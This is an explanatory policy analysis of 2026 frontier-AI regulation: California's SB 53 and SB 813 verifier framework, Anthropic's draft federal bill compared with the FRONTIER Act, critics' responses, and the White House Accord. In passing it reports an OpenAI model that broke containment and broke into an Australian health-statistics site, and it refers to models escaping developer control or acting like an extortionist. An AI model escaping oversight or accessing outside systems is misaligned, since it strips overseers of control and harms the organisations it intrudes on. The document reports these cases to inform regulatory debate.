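SB 53 also shows how hard it is to say who wrote a rule. Legislators took much of the law's structure from the labs' voluntary policies. Anthropic then took the 15-day deadline and most of its June 2026 definition of a "critical safety incident" from SB 53. Anthropic made the definition stricter by dropping SB 53's condition that the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

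### Private verifiers

California has since added a framework for auditors, which grew out of a proposal to let private bodies do much of a regulator's work. In the model described by the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a state decides what safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organisations, which compete to certify developers against those outcomes. Supporters of the model cite private experts' knowledge and speed, much as Thomas does in arguing for self-regulation.

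The non-profit Fathom turned the idea into model legislation, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the Californian bill. Under an early version, a developer that met a verifier's standards would have earned protection from lawsuits over harm its AI caused. Only that version failed, though the Institute describes the bill itself as having failed. Newsom signed a weaker SB 813 on 9 September 2026.

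*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to work out by 2028 how auditors can qualify as verifiers, but developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit, a completed audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. The final law partly answers Thomas's complaint that companies had no direct part in setting standards, since the agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups only advise the agency, which makes the decisions.

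From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, an auditor can't assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier labs.

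Connecticut's pilot scheme, which became law in spring 2026, gives companies a clearer reward for getting certified. A state department may approve up to five verifiers, and a certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

The Institute objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. SB 813 bars verifiers from accepting fees that depend on the result. But if two verifiers each charge $5 million and one is known for demanding expensive changes, the rule still allows a lab to hire the other. This gives verifiers that want repeat business a reason to be lenient.

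The Institute would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by getting it wrong. If a lab had a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, claims would average $20 million a year. An insurer that charged only $10 million to win the lab's business would lose an average of $10 million a year, whereas a careless verifier would keep its fee.

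Insurance works less well for the largest accidents. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer loses no more from a trillion-dollar catastrophe than from a billion-dollar accident. It would have little reason to charge more for the risk of the larger one, and it has no past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Anthropic's June framework suggested another remedy that might suit these cases better. Agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random, and a common industry fund could perhaps pay them.

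### Anthropic writes a bill

Companies have also influenced bills in Congress before anyone introduced them. In July 2026, senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly close to agreeing on a bipartisan bill about advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays an account from unnamed sources, says Anthropic wanted the bill to require companies to disclose risks publicly and opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek court orders against models. If the account is right, Anthropic's requests would make the bill stricter on disclosure but weaker on enforcement.

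By October Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill. Politico obtained a copy and reported on it on 16 October, and the company confirmed that it had shared the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Drafting a bill goes further than advising on someone else's, although only a member of Congress can introduce one.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises the bill's requirements for developers, who would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review each developer. The law firm points to the thresholds in the June framework for which developers would be covered.

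CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model, and the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending one.

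The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### The draft beside the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. In a statement from Obernolte's office, another sponsor, Scott Peters, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving an earlier draft. He didn't mention companies, though they may have contributed too. The table compares the text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with published descriptions of Anthropic's draft and, in two rows, the framework behind it.

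| | Anthropic's proposals | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^25 operations (June framework) | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size of company | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending (June framework) | Basic duties for all frontier developers, more for large ones, and most for those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
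| Incident reports | To Commerce; the June framework allowed 15 days | To Commerce within 72 hours |
| Detailed regulations | Almost no power for Commerce to write them | Commerce must set minimum requirements within 180 days |
| Outside reviewers | Must register with Commerce | Commerce must license those that assess the largest developers |
| Whistleblowers | Protection required | No protection from retaliation |
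| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterwards |
| State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden, but state attorneys general can help enforce the federal law |

Some criticism of Anthropic's draft also applies to the FRONTIER Act and SB 53. Mother Jones objected that the draft wouldn't let the government act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Both bills use the same thresholds as the draft, 50 people and $1 billion, though the FRONTIER Act counts more kinds of danger, including chemical and nuclear weapons and unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder or extortion if a person did it.

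Both bills also restrict other federal agencies. Under the FRONTIER Act, even the President would have to follow the bill's procedure to stop a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's framework has broader coverage than the FRONTIER Act. Its initial computing threshold is a tenth of the Act's, and the yearly review it proposes could extend coverage to cheaper models. The Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so if a company found a way to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

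The FRONTIER Act would also require verifiers to judge whether a developer controls its risks well enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is debatable, because a very useful model could pass with a higher chance of disaster than a less useful one. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove most of the financial pressure that the Institute for Law & AI wants to create, though verifiers could still lose their licences.

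The bills differ most in an emergency. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a lab's new model could help someone spread a deadly virus. Under either bill, the evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could then order the lab to withdraw the model immediately, without a hearing if the danger was urgent enough. The lab would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. The first order would last at most 45 days. The Secretary could follow it with a final order for 90 days and renew that order if the danger continued.

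Courts couldn't review the first order until a final one replaced it, unless the lab argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A lab that earned $20 billion a year from the model could lose about $2.5 billion in 45 days because of a mistaken order. Under Anthropic's draft, the lab would keep that money unless a judge agreed with Commerce, but people would stay exposed to the model while the judge decided.

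### Critics, a defender and a reply

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called Anthropic's draft "astonishingly bad". Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions on his newsletter, thezvi, found it unacceptable that Anthropic was promoting the bill at all. He argued that the FRONTIER Act had been a compromise and that the summer's incidents had since strengthened the case for regulation. He saw no reason for a company founded to promote safety to offer a weaker bill and demand broader preemption in return. He concluded that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than the government's inability to enforce rules against everyone. Mowshowitz was at a conference and hadn't read the bill, so his judgement of its details relied on people who had.

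Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought passing the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. By his reading, it would stop states from suspending a model to protect their citizens, and would make it very hard for the federal government to do so. The Commerce Department would have to show in detail that nothing else could prevent an imminent catastrophe. A judge would have to consider how suspending the model would harm the developer, but the bill did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving it in use.

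Mowshowitz reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order to stop it from further testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's bill could weaken state courts' power to grant such orders, both against OpenAI, its competitor, and against Anthropic itself if states later sought one.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft did not meet Anthropic's own condition for overriding state law, which was a federal regime at least as strong as the company's June framework. He said the draft was weaker than that framework and, in places, weaker than state laws already in force.

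Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favourable, calling the draft a "pretty reasonable" safety bill and saying no other frontier lab had offered as much. He preferred some of the draft's provisions, including those on auditors' access to information, to the FRONTIER Act's. But he thought the draft was too weak on regulations and emergency powers, and was surprised that it didn't require auditors to have a licence. He expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

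Bullock's defence of the court procedure was stronger than Mowshowitz acknowledged. Anthropic left out the powers that a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. The worry was a practical one, because the government's order in June had kept Anthropic's most advanced models suspended for nearly three weeks. But preventing abuse doesn't require letting a model run until a judge rules. Under an alternative listed in Anthropic's own framework, the government could act first in an emergency, but its order would expire unless a court upheld it. That would protect both the public and the company better than either bill.

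Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days later. Mowshowitz published the reply with his objections. Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legal language for a small number of congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. He made four main points:

- Preemption should be narrow. Anthropic would revise the draft to make clear that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and a lab's ability to shut down a model.
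- Courts should act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, but should apply a meaningful standard. The bar mustn't be so high that the government can never use the power.
- The figures for deaths and damage came from Californian law, and it was probably time to reconsider them.
- The draft already reflected the summer's incidents. A court could stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, and a lab would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems.

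The last of these changes would probably have covered the OpenAI model that broke into the Australian health-statistics site, though the June definition might not have. Mowshowitz welcomed the power over internal use as a big improvement. He rejected the comparison with workplace safety, partly because an AI accident might be impossible to undo. He also noted that under workplace law, officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

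Cimino's reply shows that public criticism can influence a company's draft. He offered to change the preemption clause after critics read a leaked copy of the text, which congressional offices had received privately. But on 5 November, Baker Botts was still calling the bill an "early, private draft", and no sponsor or revised text had become public. The FRONTIER Act had five sponsors and was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November.

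### An accord without obligations

Companies have the most control over a text that binds them only if they sign. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of control:

- controls during training and deployment, to make sure that models don't break into systems or help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks;
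- internal teams that check whether those controls work and fix any problems;
- outside auditors who check the same thing independently;
- an independent committee of each company's board, which reads the audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

On paper this goes further than SB 53, which doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. But the one-page accord says the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies, points out that nobody can prove such a statement false. A company that never hired an auditor could still believe that companies should.

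The accord sets no penalty, but its weak wording still matters. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can be a form of deception. The commission would have had more to enforce if the accord had included a dated promise to hire an auditor instead of a statement of belief.

The signatories' firmest commitment is that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", which means writing more rules together. The text may require so little of them because all six had to agree on it despite their sharp disagreements about regulation.

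### What companies add and remove

Anthropic's position has been fairly consistent since 2024. It supports duties to test, publish and report, and has sometimes asked for more of them than legislators planned. It resists letting officials punish or stop a company on their own judgement. It sought to limit penalties imposed before any harm had occurred in SB 1047, opposed the injunction power in the Senate bill, and required Commerce to go through a judge to act against labs in its own draft. This could reflect a principled fear of government power, which its experience in June would justify. A company that expected to do well under disclosure rules and badly under a ban would also want these terms.

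OpenAI has cared more about which government makes the rules. It opposed SB 1047 largely on that ground and later tried to get California to accept compliance with European or federal rules. Its blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, includes severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these duties depend on testing methods that don't exist yet, and that the blueprint doesn't specify what has to come first. So a company can sincerely propose such a duty and face no practical burden from it for years.

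Neither company's texts are weaker in every respect than what legislators wrote. Anthropic's proposals cover cheaper models than the FRONTIER Act does, and they protect whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises Obernolte and Trahan for failing to protect them. Legislators could take those clauses and leave out the emergency procedure, since they don't need to accept a company's bill as a package.

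Anthropic publishes more of its positions than most companies, so much less is known about what the others asked for. Federal lobbying reports help only a little. They show that OpenAI's spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though on many subjects besides AI. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

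Election spending can be much larger. Meta put $65 million into politics before the 2026 midterms and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes. Lobbying reports don't include such spending. In them, companies name the bills they lobbied on but needn't disclose whether they wanted the bills to pass or which words they asked legislators to change.
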